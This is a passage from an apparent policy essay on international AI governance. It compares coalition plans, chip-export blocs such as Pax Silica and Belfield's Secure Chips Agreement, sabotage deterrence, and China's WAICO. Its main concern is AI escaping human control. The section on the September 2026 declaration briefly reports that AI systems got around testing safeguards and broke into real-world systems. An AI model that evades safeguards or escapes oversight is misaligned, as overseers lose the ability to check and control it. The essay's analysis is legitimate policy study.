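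Davidson's later demands are more extreme. Middle powers could insist on the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. They could also demand that the United States build a superintelligence that would refuse to help crush them. Davidson concedes that a truly binding version would require the United States to hand military and political power to AI permanently, which it might consider insane. Middle powers could also ask for a pause, but he thinks the United States might refuse and that a pause would only postpone superintelligence.

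The two plans use the same leverage in conflicting ways. Under Davidson's plan, a country would supply American data centres with chips and host some of them, which would speed up the race that Conjecture and ControlAI want to stop. In return, the country would ask for access to American AI. Washington can grant that more easily than it can agree to stop, and a single country can start bargaining without waiting for countries with a fifth of the world's population to sign. But access would not protect a country if the AI escaped human control. The better plan depends on whether a government fears the United States or superintelligence more.

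For now, governments are behaving more as Davidson recommends. On 15 November 2026, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains with the United States, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. The signatories can still join another coalition later, but the declaration ties several of the most important chip suppliers more closely to the United States, along with India, whose membership could decide whether a coalition meets the population threshold.

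### Dangerous research as an armed attack

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with few exceptions. One is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A country that trains an AI model on its own territory has not attacked anyone in the ordinary sense. Conjecture and ControlAI must therefore show that a state may strike before an attack, and that dangerous research counts as preparing one.

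Lawyers disagree about the first point. Those who think a state may strike first usually require the threat to be imminent. Many rely on a standard that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out in the 1840s, that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that might lead to ASI in a year or two does not fit that description well, because diplomats still have time to act. Conjecture and ControlAI could answer that by the time the danger is beyond doubt, nobody will be able to stop it.

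Israel made a similar argument in 1981, after it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that had not yet started operating. It said it had to act before Iraq could build a bomb. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. This is the closest precedent for bombing a data centre to prevent an ASI, and it counts against the coalition's argument.

The second point is harder still. A government that built ASI to dominate its rivals might be said to be preparing an attack. But if the danger is that the AI escapes human control, the government intends no attack and would be one of the victims. Its recklessness might justify many kinds of pressure, but the law of self-defence covers attacks, not reckless experiments.

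The coalition couldn't solve this by writing a broader right of self-defence into its own agreement. The United States and China would not have consented to it, and Article 103 of the Charter gives a state's duties under the Charter priority over its duties under other treaties. The declaration might still be useful. Even states that break the ban on force have usually felt obliged to justify themselves, most often by claiming self-defence (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An agreed text would give members a common justification and let outsiders know in advance what might provoke an attack. Over many years, it might also change how other governments interpret the law.

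The same study finds that the rule against forcing treaties on other countries has been highly effective. A coalition could therefore use force to stop a project, but force would be nearly useless for making a government sign a treaty. A coalition that bombed a laboratory to stop a project could at least claim self-defence, whereas bombing it to make the government sign would undermine both that claim and the treaty.

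### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think countries will sabotage each other's AI projects whatever the law permits. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one great power came close to ASI, its rivals would fear for their survival and attack its data centres, first with cyberattacks and then perhaps with missiles. Knowing this, they argue, no country would race ahead openly. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty also warns that states may turn to pre-emptive military action, and offers the treaty as a way to avoid it.

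Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. Delaney puts the probability at about 70 percent. A critic could reply that even an early ASI would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, so China might not be so vulnerable.
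2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60 percent, if the first claim holds. China might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying. It might also never find the right moment, because AI improves gradually and no single step is clearly the one that justifies an attack.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60 percent too, if the first two hold. It might think China was bluffing, or move its data centres underground and carry on.

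Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about a 25 percent chance that sabotage would slow AI in this way. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, but they are useful for seeing what would change if middle powers took China's place.

Middle powers have at least as much reason as China to fear an American ASI, since they cannot catch up. Delaney makes this point about Russia. The coalition's published red lines would also help with the problem of gradual progress, although Delaney thinks some ambiguity can deter too. The third claim would be weakened most. Washington has to take the risk of nuclear war with China seriously, but few middle powers have nuclear weapons, and many depend on the United States for their defence. If the chance of Washington backing down fell from 60 percent to an illustrative 20 percent, the total would fall to about 8 percent.

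Cyberattacks are the most plausible form of sabotage for such a coalition, because states already carry them out and some middle powers are good at them. At best, they would delay the two leaders. Delaney argues that a lasting standoff would need some way of checking that nobody was secretly building ASI, so even after successful sabotage, the coalition would still need the verification scheme it wanted at the start.

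### The declaration of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration on AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at the UN General Assembly. Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. They warn that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems.

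They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

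The last request resembles the beginning of a verification scheme, but the declaration contains nothing to make anyone accept such a scheme. It has no penalties, trade measures or limits on development, and does not specify the capability thresholds. It is not binding and does not create the institution it describes, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the declaration also does not call for a slowdown.

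The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea, so the list lacks several of the richest middle powers and the most populous one. The 20 countries have about 500 million people, or 6 percent of the world's population. Adding the whole D7 would raise that to only about 12 percent.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, seems to want to persuade the superpowers rather than pressure them. He told Politico that guardrails would benefit both, according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. He would like a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but is open to other arrangements so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, suggested taking the idea to the smaller G7 and G20.

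Some of the missing countries took part in a second initiative in November. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together governments and companies for what the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents as a shared commitment to safe and widely available AI. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, but the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. Britain will chair the G20, which includes the United States and China, in 2027 and plans to put AI near the top of the agenda.

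## A bloc led by the United States that withholds chips and models

Some supporters of safety restrictions want the United States to lead its allies and leave China outside, at least at first. This would spare middle powers a confrontation with the United States and would not require the United States to trust China. The bloc could also build on existing export controls, because the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022 and several allies have joined it. A safety bloc could turn those controls into an inducement by selling chips to any country that regulates its AI developers well enough.

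### The case for starting with allies

The allies already control most of the chip supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the places that matter most. He points out that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, whereas each dual-use nuclear good under export controls has between six and 59. These five governments could therefore start on their own, while the plan by Conjecture and ControlAI can't start until countries with a fifth of the world's population join.

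Allies can also check on one another more easily than rivals can. An American company would probably object less to British inspectors in its data centres than to Chinese ones. The United States already shares intelligence with Britain and Canada, and in 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of government institutes that test AI models. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage is one reason a joint American and Chinese project to build advanced AI is neither feasible nor desirable.

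Selling chips gives the bloc repeated chances to apply pressure. A country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying, and if it drops its safety rules, the suppliers can refuse its next order.

The United States would also have to give up less under this plan than under the MIRI draft, because it could keep its lead and keep its secrets from China.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote his proposal in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. He models it on the nuclear system, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks safeguards and the NPT bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't meet them. An International AI Agency would write safety standards and check that countries follow them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the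 most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had cleared.

He expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. Other countries could qualify by tracking their advanced chips and bringing their own laws into line with the agency's standards. Those standards would develop out of rules that Belfield wants governments to adopt at home:

- A developer would notify its government before any training run above a set size, and eventually show that the run was acceptably safe. The usual threshold when Belfield wrote was 10²⁶ FLOP, and he expected it to rise.
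- It would protect its models against theft. By a scale that the think tank RAND devised, no AI company in 2024 was secure enough to reliably keep out organised cybercriminals.
- The largest data centres would report how customers used their chips, and auditors might inspect them.
- Independent testers would examine finished models, and a regulator could eventually refuse to let a company release one.

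The agreement would also forbid members to use their own chips for "excessively risky" training runs. This rule would restrain the bloc itself, but it depends on later negotiations about which runs are too risky. Belfield's agency would promote AI as well as regulate it, and his rules are much looser than MIRI's. Developers would face scrutiny, rather than a ban, above a threshold a hundred times higher than the level at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether.

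Outsiders would also lose less, because Belfield would restrict only the best data-centre chips and the most advanced equipment for making them, while the MIRI draft covers ordinary processors as well. He and his colleagues estimate that the restricted chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A country outside the agreement could still buy phones, laptops and cars, but it could not build a data centre for training frontier models.

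The United Arab Emirates, for example, buys many advanced chips and had no effective rules for frontier AI when Belfield wrote. Under his agreement, it would have to pass such rules, register its chips and let the agency check them before it could place another large order. If it later stopped complying, it would lose access until it complied again and the members had reassessed its case. Belfield admits that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent such treatment.

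He would build the system in four stages:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record who owns it. Reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start this registry.
2. Each company that handles a chip takes responsibility for it. If the chip disappears, the last recorded holder has to answer for it. Random audits check the records.
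3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a signal, refuse to join a large cluster, or stop working unless someone regularly renews its permission.
4. Members refuse large sales to countries that do not take part in the agency.

The first three stages are just as useful for ordinary export controls. Only the fourth makes access depend on safety, so a government that cared only about keeping chips from China could stop after the third.

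Belfield considers the objection that restrictions encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and home-grown chips, and replies that the existing controls already do this. Another objection is that the agreement, like the NPT, would divide countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. China might also see the agreement as hostile, but Belfield points out that it would give China a way to regain access, which the existing controls don't.

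Belfield hoped to build on rules like the executive order that in 2024 required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The United States would now have to restore its own rule before it could fairly demand one from the Emirates.

### Keeping chips and models from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expect countries to sabotage each other's AI projects, propose another version of the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its chapter on nonproliferation argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

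A company selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Trusted companies could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from cameras that reveal tampering. They would also check that owners had scrapped the chips they declared obsolete. A smuggler could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases.

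The chips would help enforce the rules. New firmware, the code that runs closest to the hardware, could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and shut it down if it was in the wrong country. Firmware could also require regular permission for the chip to keep running, or let it connect only to approved chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

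They also want to protect a model's weights, the numbers a developer produces by training it. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. They propose an international agreement never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist, because terrorists could use such a model to engineer a disease.

But they do not think AI companies can realistically stop the most capable governments from stealing their model weights. Trying could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They estimate that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. A bloc that refuses to serve Chinese customers might therefore still lose its models to Chinese spies.

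The chapter is almost entirely about denying access, and a pariah state could not regain it by passing a safety law. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will start guarding its own chips once it sees the United States doing so, because neither country wants terrorists to have them, but the plan does not use chips to change China's policy. They rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers. Their tracking system resembles Belfield's first three stages, but they do not propose the fourth.

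### The proposals at the G7 summit

On 17 June 2026, the heads of several AI companies raised the idea of an American-led group at a private lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Because the lunch was private, the public accounts come from unnamed sources and a company briefing. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Amodei proposed that countries cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, and that they exclude China. He also wanted them to work together against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

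Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted" standards for testing AI, analyze its risks impartially and help countries cooperate. Global acceptance would be difficult without China. Mark Carney, who had warned in January about great powers using supply chains as leverage, agreed that the United States could take a leading role.

Neither proposal, as reported, would limit what members could build. Altman's standards could become a safety condition if countries had to meet them to buy chips or use models, but the accounts mention no such requirement.

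### The order to cut off Anthropic's models

A few days before the lunch, the US government had shown how quickly it could withhold a model. The Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Emirati newspaper The National. Anthropic said the department had warned that the models could be compromised and could fall into the wrong hands.

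The order alarmed European governments. According to ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*, Macron warned that the United States would damage its own AI companies if it could cut off access overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democracies needed frontier models to protect their critical infrastructure. By 18 June the talks between Anthropic and the White House had turned to AI security rules, according to a Politico report listed in a newsletter by the consultancy FGS Global (2026).

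Models give the bloc more leverage than chips in one way. A country can use chips for years after buying them, but most people use frontier models on the developer's computers, and the developer can end their access at once. The bloc could therefore quickly cut off a member that broke its safety rules. The June order, however, gave foreign governments no condition to meet and treated allies and rivals alike. A government that saw this would have reason to doubt an American promise of access in return for adopting safety rules, and more reason to fund its own models.

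### Pax Silica

The United States already leads a bloc of this kind, Pax Silica, though its members have accepted no common limits on AI development. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The bloc had 26 signatories by late November 2026, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

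Pax Silica's members now include all five of Belfield's key chip suppliers. The National lists the Netherlands, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* includes Taiwan. But the members depend heavily on China for raw materials. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. According to VOA, the State Department has said that Pax Silica aims to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit it to apply pressure, and not to isolate any one country.

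Three documents set out what its partners have agreed:

| Document | Signatories | Main promises | Closest it comes to a safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Seven at first, later 26 | Members will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology | It calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Members support "pro-innovation regulation" and wider access to computing power | It supports "secure and trusted" AI |
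| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten | Members will protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together | It mentions the risk that someone might misuse sensitive technologies |

None of the three makes membership or access depend on a safety restriction. The *Pax Silica Declaration* asks for reliable suppliers, fair market practices and cooperation in keeping sensitive technology away from others, but it does not define a trusted partner. The United States had previously planned tighter control, even over friendly countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule, rescinded in May 2025, would have required licences for many exports of AI chips. In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment noted that Pax Silica had reversed that approach and did not yet require any licences.

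The June statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, favours growth over restrictions. Its signatories want a "pro-growth regulatory environment" where companies can test and deploy AI, and plan to explore exporting it together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". In New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, he said the United States believed in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and would resist burdensome regulation from abroad.

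Under Belfield's plan, the United Arab Emirates would have had to regulate frontier AI before it could buy more chips in bulk. Instead it has joined Pax Silica, which offers its partners access without that condition.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The newest text comes closest to a common policy on withholding technology. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration that ten countries signed on 15 November. The declaration defines sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and could either give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage or endanger the signatories if misused or transferred without permission. It defines critical infrastructure to include ports, communications, energy and digital platforms. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor".

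They do not say what anyone must do. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), the declaration creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export controls on China. The details will have to come from five proposed working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
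- the security and resilience of AI

The last group could take up safety testing, although its name suggests a focus on hacking and theft. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that officials discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, so the first results may come by May 2027.

European governments have been more hesitant. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition three days before the signing. 凤凰网, drawing on Financial Times reporting, said some EU members fear that the American rules are too broad and would limit their freedom to set technology policy. The Standard still counted ten signatories in the week after the Shenzhen meeting, so Germany, the Netherlands and the other Europeans that Helberg expected to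 join had apparently not yet signed. Without the Netherlands, the declaration does not cover the only company that makes EUV machines. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that even with that company, Europe bargains poorly because it has no unified policy for its chip industry.

Some signatories also want to keep working with China. Within days, Australia agreed to hold talks with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of cooperating on AI in health care and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs both to Pax Silica and to the rival organisation that China launched in July.

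Bean, who supports Pax Silica, writes that it has produced few tangible results. One that could be useful to a safety bloc is a pilot project called Pax Pass. It will approve shipments of AI goods through Panama in advance and verify the cargo, mainly to speed them up. Bean thinks its tracking data could also help to enforce export controls on chips, which would make Pax Pass a small part of Belfield's registry.

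### Would the bloc restrain its own members?

Opponents argue that such a bloc protects its members' lead without making them more careful. Many supporters do give protecting that lead as their reason. Feith's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), a Hudson Institute fellow's statement to the US Senate, defends export controls as a way to preserve America's technological, economic and security advantages. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* calls for Pax Silica to do more to protect American businesses and keep their technology from adversaries.

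Suppose chip controls increased the American lead over China from eight months to 14. American developers could spend the extra six months testing their models and still release them eight months ahead. They could also spend those months building something more dangerous. We can't predict which they will choose from the controls alone, since the controls would be the same in both cases.

Supporters who care about safety reply that only a country with a lead can safely slow down. Amodei argues that democracies cannot safely slow by more than their lead. If so, controls that lengthen the lead make more caution possible. Belfield's proposal would bind the members too. He also suggests that the United States, its allies and the leading companies eventually pool their largest training runs in one project. He expects the project to be far enough ahead to avoid cutting corners, and thinks that giving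 several governments a say would make it harder for one of them to misuse the results. His main precedent is the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States and its allies paid for together, though he admits that it became notorious for delays and rising costs.

This is a good answer to the claim that an allied bloc cannot restrain its members, but a weaker one to the claim that this bloc will not, because Pax Silica has adopted the shared supply chains without the limits on training.

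The United States would be the hardest member to restrain. The other members could refuse to sell chips to the Emirates if they broke Belfield's rules, but if an American company began an excessively risky training run with its government's approval, the Netherlands and South Korea would have to withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips from their most powerful ally. Belfield recognizes that allies have this leverage, and imagines them threatening to build AI together without the United States. But he doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could risk losing American protection against China.

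The allies could begin with a smaller request. Australia and Singapore have signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the September call for mandatory testing of frontier models. Finland and Norway, which launched that call, also belong to Pax Silica. Together, the four countries could propose that partners have to test their most capable models before release to keep buying chips. The United States would have to accept the same rule for its own developers, and its response would show whether it wants the bloc to promote safety or only to secure the supply of chips.

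## The case against exclusion

All the coalitions described so far would pressure outsiders by excluding them from something. Opponents of exclusion want every country to help write the rules and to share the technology. China's government makes this case most loudly. The day after ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese government spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed groupings and ideological dividing lines, according to VOA.

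*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes an economic case against exclusion. It argues that AI software depends on open collaboration, hardware on factories in many countries, and applications on varied markets, so excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and lose foreign companies their Chinese customers. The MIRI researchers want slower innovation, so this argument won't persuade them or anyone else who wants AI to slow down. The claims that exclusion wouldn't slow outsiders for long, and that it would make outsiders less willing to accept restrictions, are stronger objections to their position.

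### Encryption and GPS

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, as a munition. To keep secure communications from adversaries, it generally let companies export only weak versions. The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key. A 40-bit key, a common limit for exported software, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while a 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying values on about 250 university computers.

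Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Supporters later exported its code legally by printing it in books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that the controls reduced their sales without stopping the spread, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled them.

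*Sovereign by necessity?* compares encryption to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and copy at almost no cost. It adds that experts can take their knowledge of how to build frontier systems to whichever country offers them the most. Both points suggest that a coalition would struggle to contain released models or published methods. The comparison is weaker for chips, which can't be copied over the internet. A frontier model also needs thousands of specialised processors, whereas encryption ran on ordinary computers. Foreign governments also had no safety condition they could meet to get the encryption controls lifted.

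The second precedent involves allies. The United States let civilians use GPS, its military satellite navigation system, but deliberately degraded their signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. It stopped in May 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments approved their own system, Galileo, in March 2002, despite a Pentagon warning that its signals might interfere with military GPS. The two sides settled that dispute in 2004, and Galileo began offering services in December 2016.

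Europe spent billions of euros on Galileo to replace GPS, which its ally the United States provided free and had just improved. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that the possibility of losing the signal was enough to justify the project. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou for the same reason, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars.

A frontier model that runs on its developer's computers closely resembles GPS, because the provider can switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled the two models for everyone to comply with the Commerce Department's order, because it could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model only on 1 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* considers American assurances even less credible for AI than for GPS, because the companies that own the models also answer to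 shareholders and creditors.

But building a rival to the best AI models is much harder than building a second GPS, because the frontier keeps advancing. According to the same paper, the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continued for five years, a newcomer would have to spend between 32 and 525 times what today's leader spends to catch up (2⁵ and 3.5⁵). The paper concludes that only a handful of states could achieve full national capability. The GPS precedent is therefore better evidence that excluded countries will try to build their own AI than that they will succeed.

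Supporters of clubs can also point out that Galileo took more than 14 years to go from approval to first services. A delay that long would help a coalition that wanted only to buy time, but it would do little for one that wanted other countries to sign. Belfield's reply that existing controls already push countries to make their own chips is reasonable for China but not for Brazil or Indonesia. Those two don't have a reason to seek other suppliers now, but a new coalition could give them one.

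### Inspection and the suspicion of containment

An inspector who visits a data centre learns where it is, what chips it contains and perhaps how its owner trains models. Governments have good reason to guard this information because American strategists openly discuss sabotaging rival projects. Opponents of exclusion argue that a country already cut off from chips has little left to lose by refusing inspectors. It has reason to admit them only if it believes the coalition will then lift the ban.

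Relations between Washington and Beijing only partly support this. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents, but VOA reports that it was still not working in mid-November. Yet four years of chip controls had not ended the talks. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides would look for ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. Neither country lets the other inspect its data centres, but there is little sign that either would have allowed inspections without the controls.

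A demand for safety can also look like an attempt to hold a rival back. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control but also opposed stretching the idea of national security and placing one country's security above others', according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The suspicion is easy to hold because many American politicians defend chip controls as a way to preserve their country's lead.

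The dispute over Pax Pass, the American cargo-tracking pilot in Panama, is one example. In September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about media claims that the project served a technological blockade of China. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "exclusive groupings" and geopolitical calculations would hold back Latin America and the rest of the Global South. The media claims had some basis because, as Bean points out, the tracking data could help enforce export controls.

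A coalition can answer the charge of containment by accepting the same limits and inspections that it demands of others. A training cap that stopped American companies as well as Chinese ones would be hard to explain as an attempt to protect an American lead. The MIRI draft meets this standard, and Belfield's plan would too if its members agreed on strict enough rules for themselves. Pax Silica does not meet it because it doesn't limit anyone's development.

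Suspicion of rivals also can't explain every refusal. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration threatened nobody, and neither China nor the United States signed it.

### Who has the right to set rules for everyone

Science and Technology Daily also argues that AI governance concerns all humanity, so a few countries cannot define it. This objection would hold even if exclusion worked perfectly. An AI disaster would harm people everywhere, and so would a coalition that withheld useful medicines or cheap software. Yet the San Francisco Declaration has ten signatories, while the UN has 193 members. The countries with the most to withhold also create most of the danger. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent.

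Mao Ning made a similar point in June when she said AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Taken seriously, that principle would also rule out the MIRI plan, which gives China a veto, and the guardrails that Trump says he and Xi will draw up between them.

Supporters of clubs reply that no country needs the world's permission to stop selling its own chips. This is a good defence of an export ban, but a weaker one of telling other countries what they may train, and weaker still of destroying their data centres, as the MIRI draft would allow in extreme cases. To justify those steps, supporters have to argue that no government should be free to impose the risk of extinction on the rest. They can add that if every country had to agree first, any one of them could leave all the others unprotected by refusing.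 The population threshold proposed by Conjecture and ControlAI is a compromise, since it requires broad support without giving every government a veto.

### The UN dialogue

The most inclusive alternative is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members met with companies, researchers and civil society. The agenda covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

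In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means developing the skills and infrastructure a country needs to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A coalition that offers a poor country only safety rules is therefore probably not offering what its government wants most.

The UN's 40-member scientific panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. The panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI's risks is clear, it may be too late to act. But Bengio and Ressa chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. The American representative, a White House adviser, emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

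The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate ends with that meeting. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding rules, and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

### China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has started its own organisation outside the UN system, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July,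 according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country joined the organization at the start. China has since invited the European Commission to join, according to a Brussels report cited in Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*.

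According to Magliveras, WAICO aims to make human-centred AI available to all, create a fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, narrow the gap in access between countries, and jointly address its risks. Its work includes matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, aligning technical standards and supporting open-source development. It covers only civilian AI. Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no conditions for membership.

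The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China ratified first, and Russia's government approved the agreement in November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Decisions need a quorum of two-thirds of the members, so with only three members, two could meet and decide for the whole organisation. Magliveras warns that WAICO could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

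So far, WAICO promises its members help rather than restraint. The day after the signing, Xi announced 5,000 places for developing countries on AI training courses and seminars. Veronika Blablová, a contributor to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly gathers existing Chinese projects under one name. She expects it to help China find customers for its AI and supporters for its positions at the UN. Another contributor, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, fears it will spread rules that let governments control information.

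China has much to gain from the case against exclusion because it is the main target of American chip controls and leads in open models that other countries can adopt cheaply. It also restricts exports of its own minerals when that suits it. Capri (2026) argues in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that both Washington and Beijing put economic and strategic advantage before AI safety. Beijing's motives don't make its arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look at what it asks of WAICO's members, which is almost nothing. None of the purposes and functions that Magliveras lists include limiting training runs, carrying out inspections or penalising dangerous projects.

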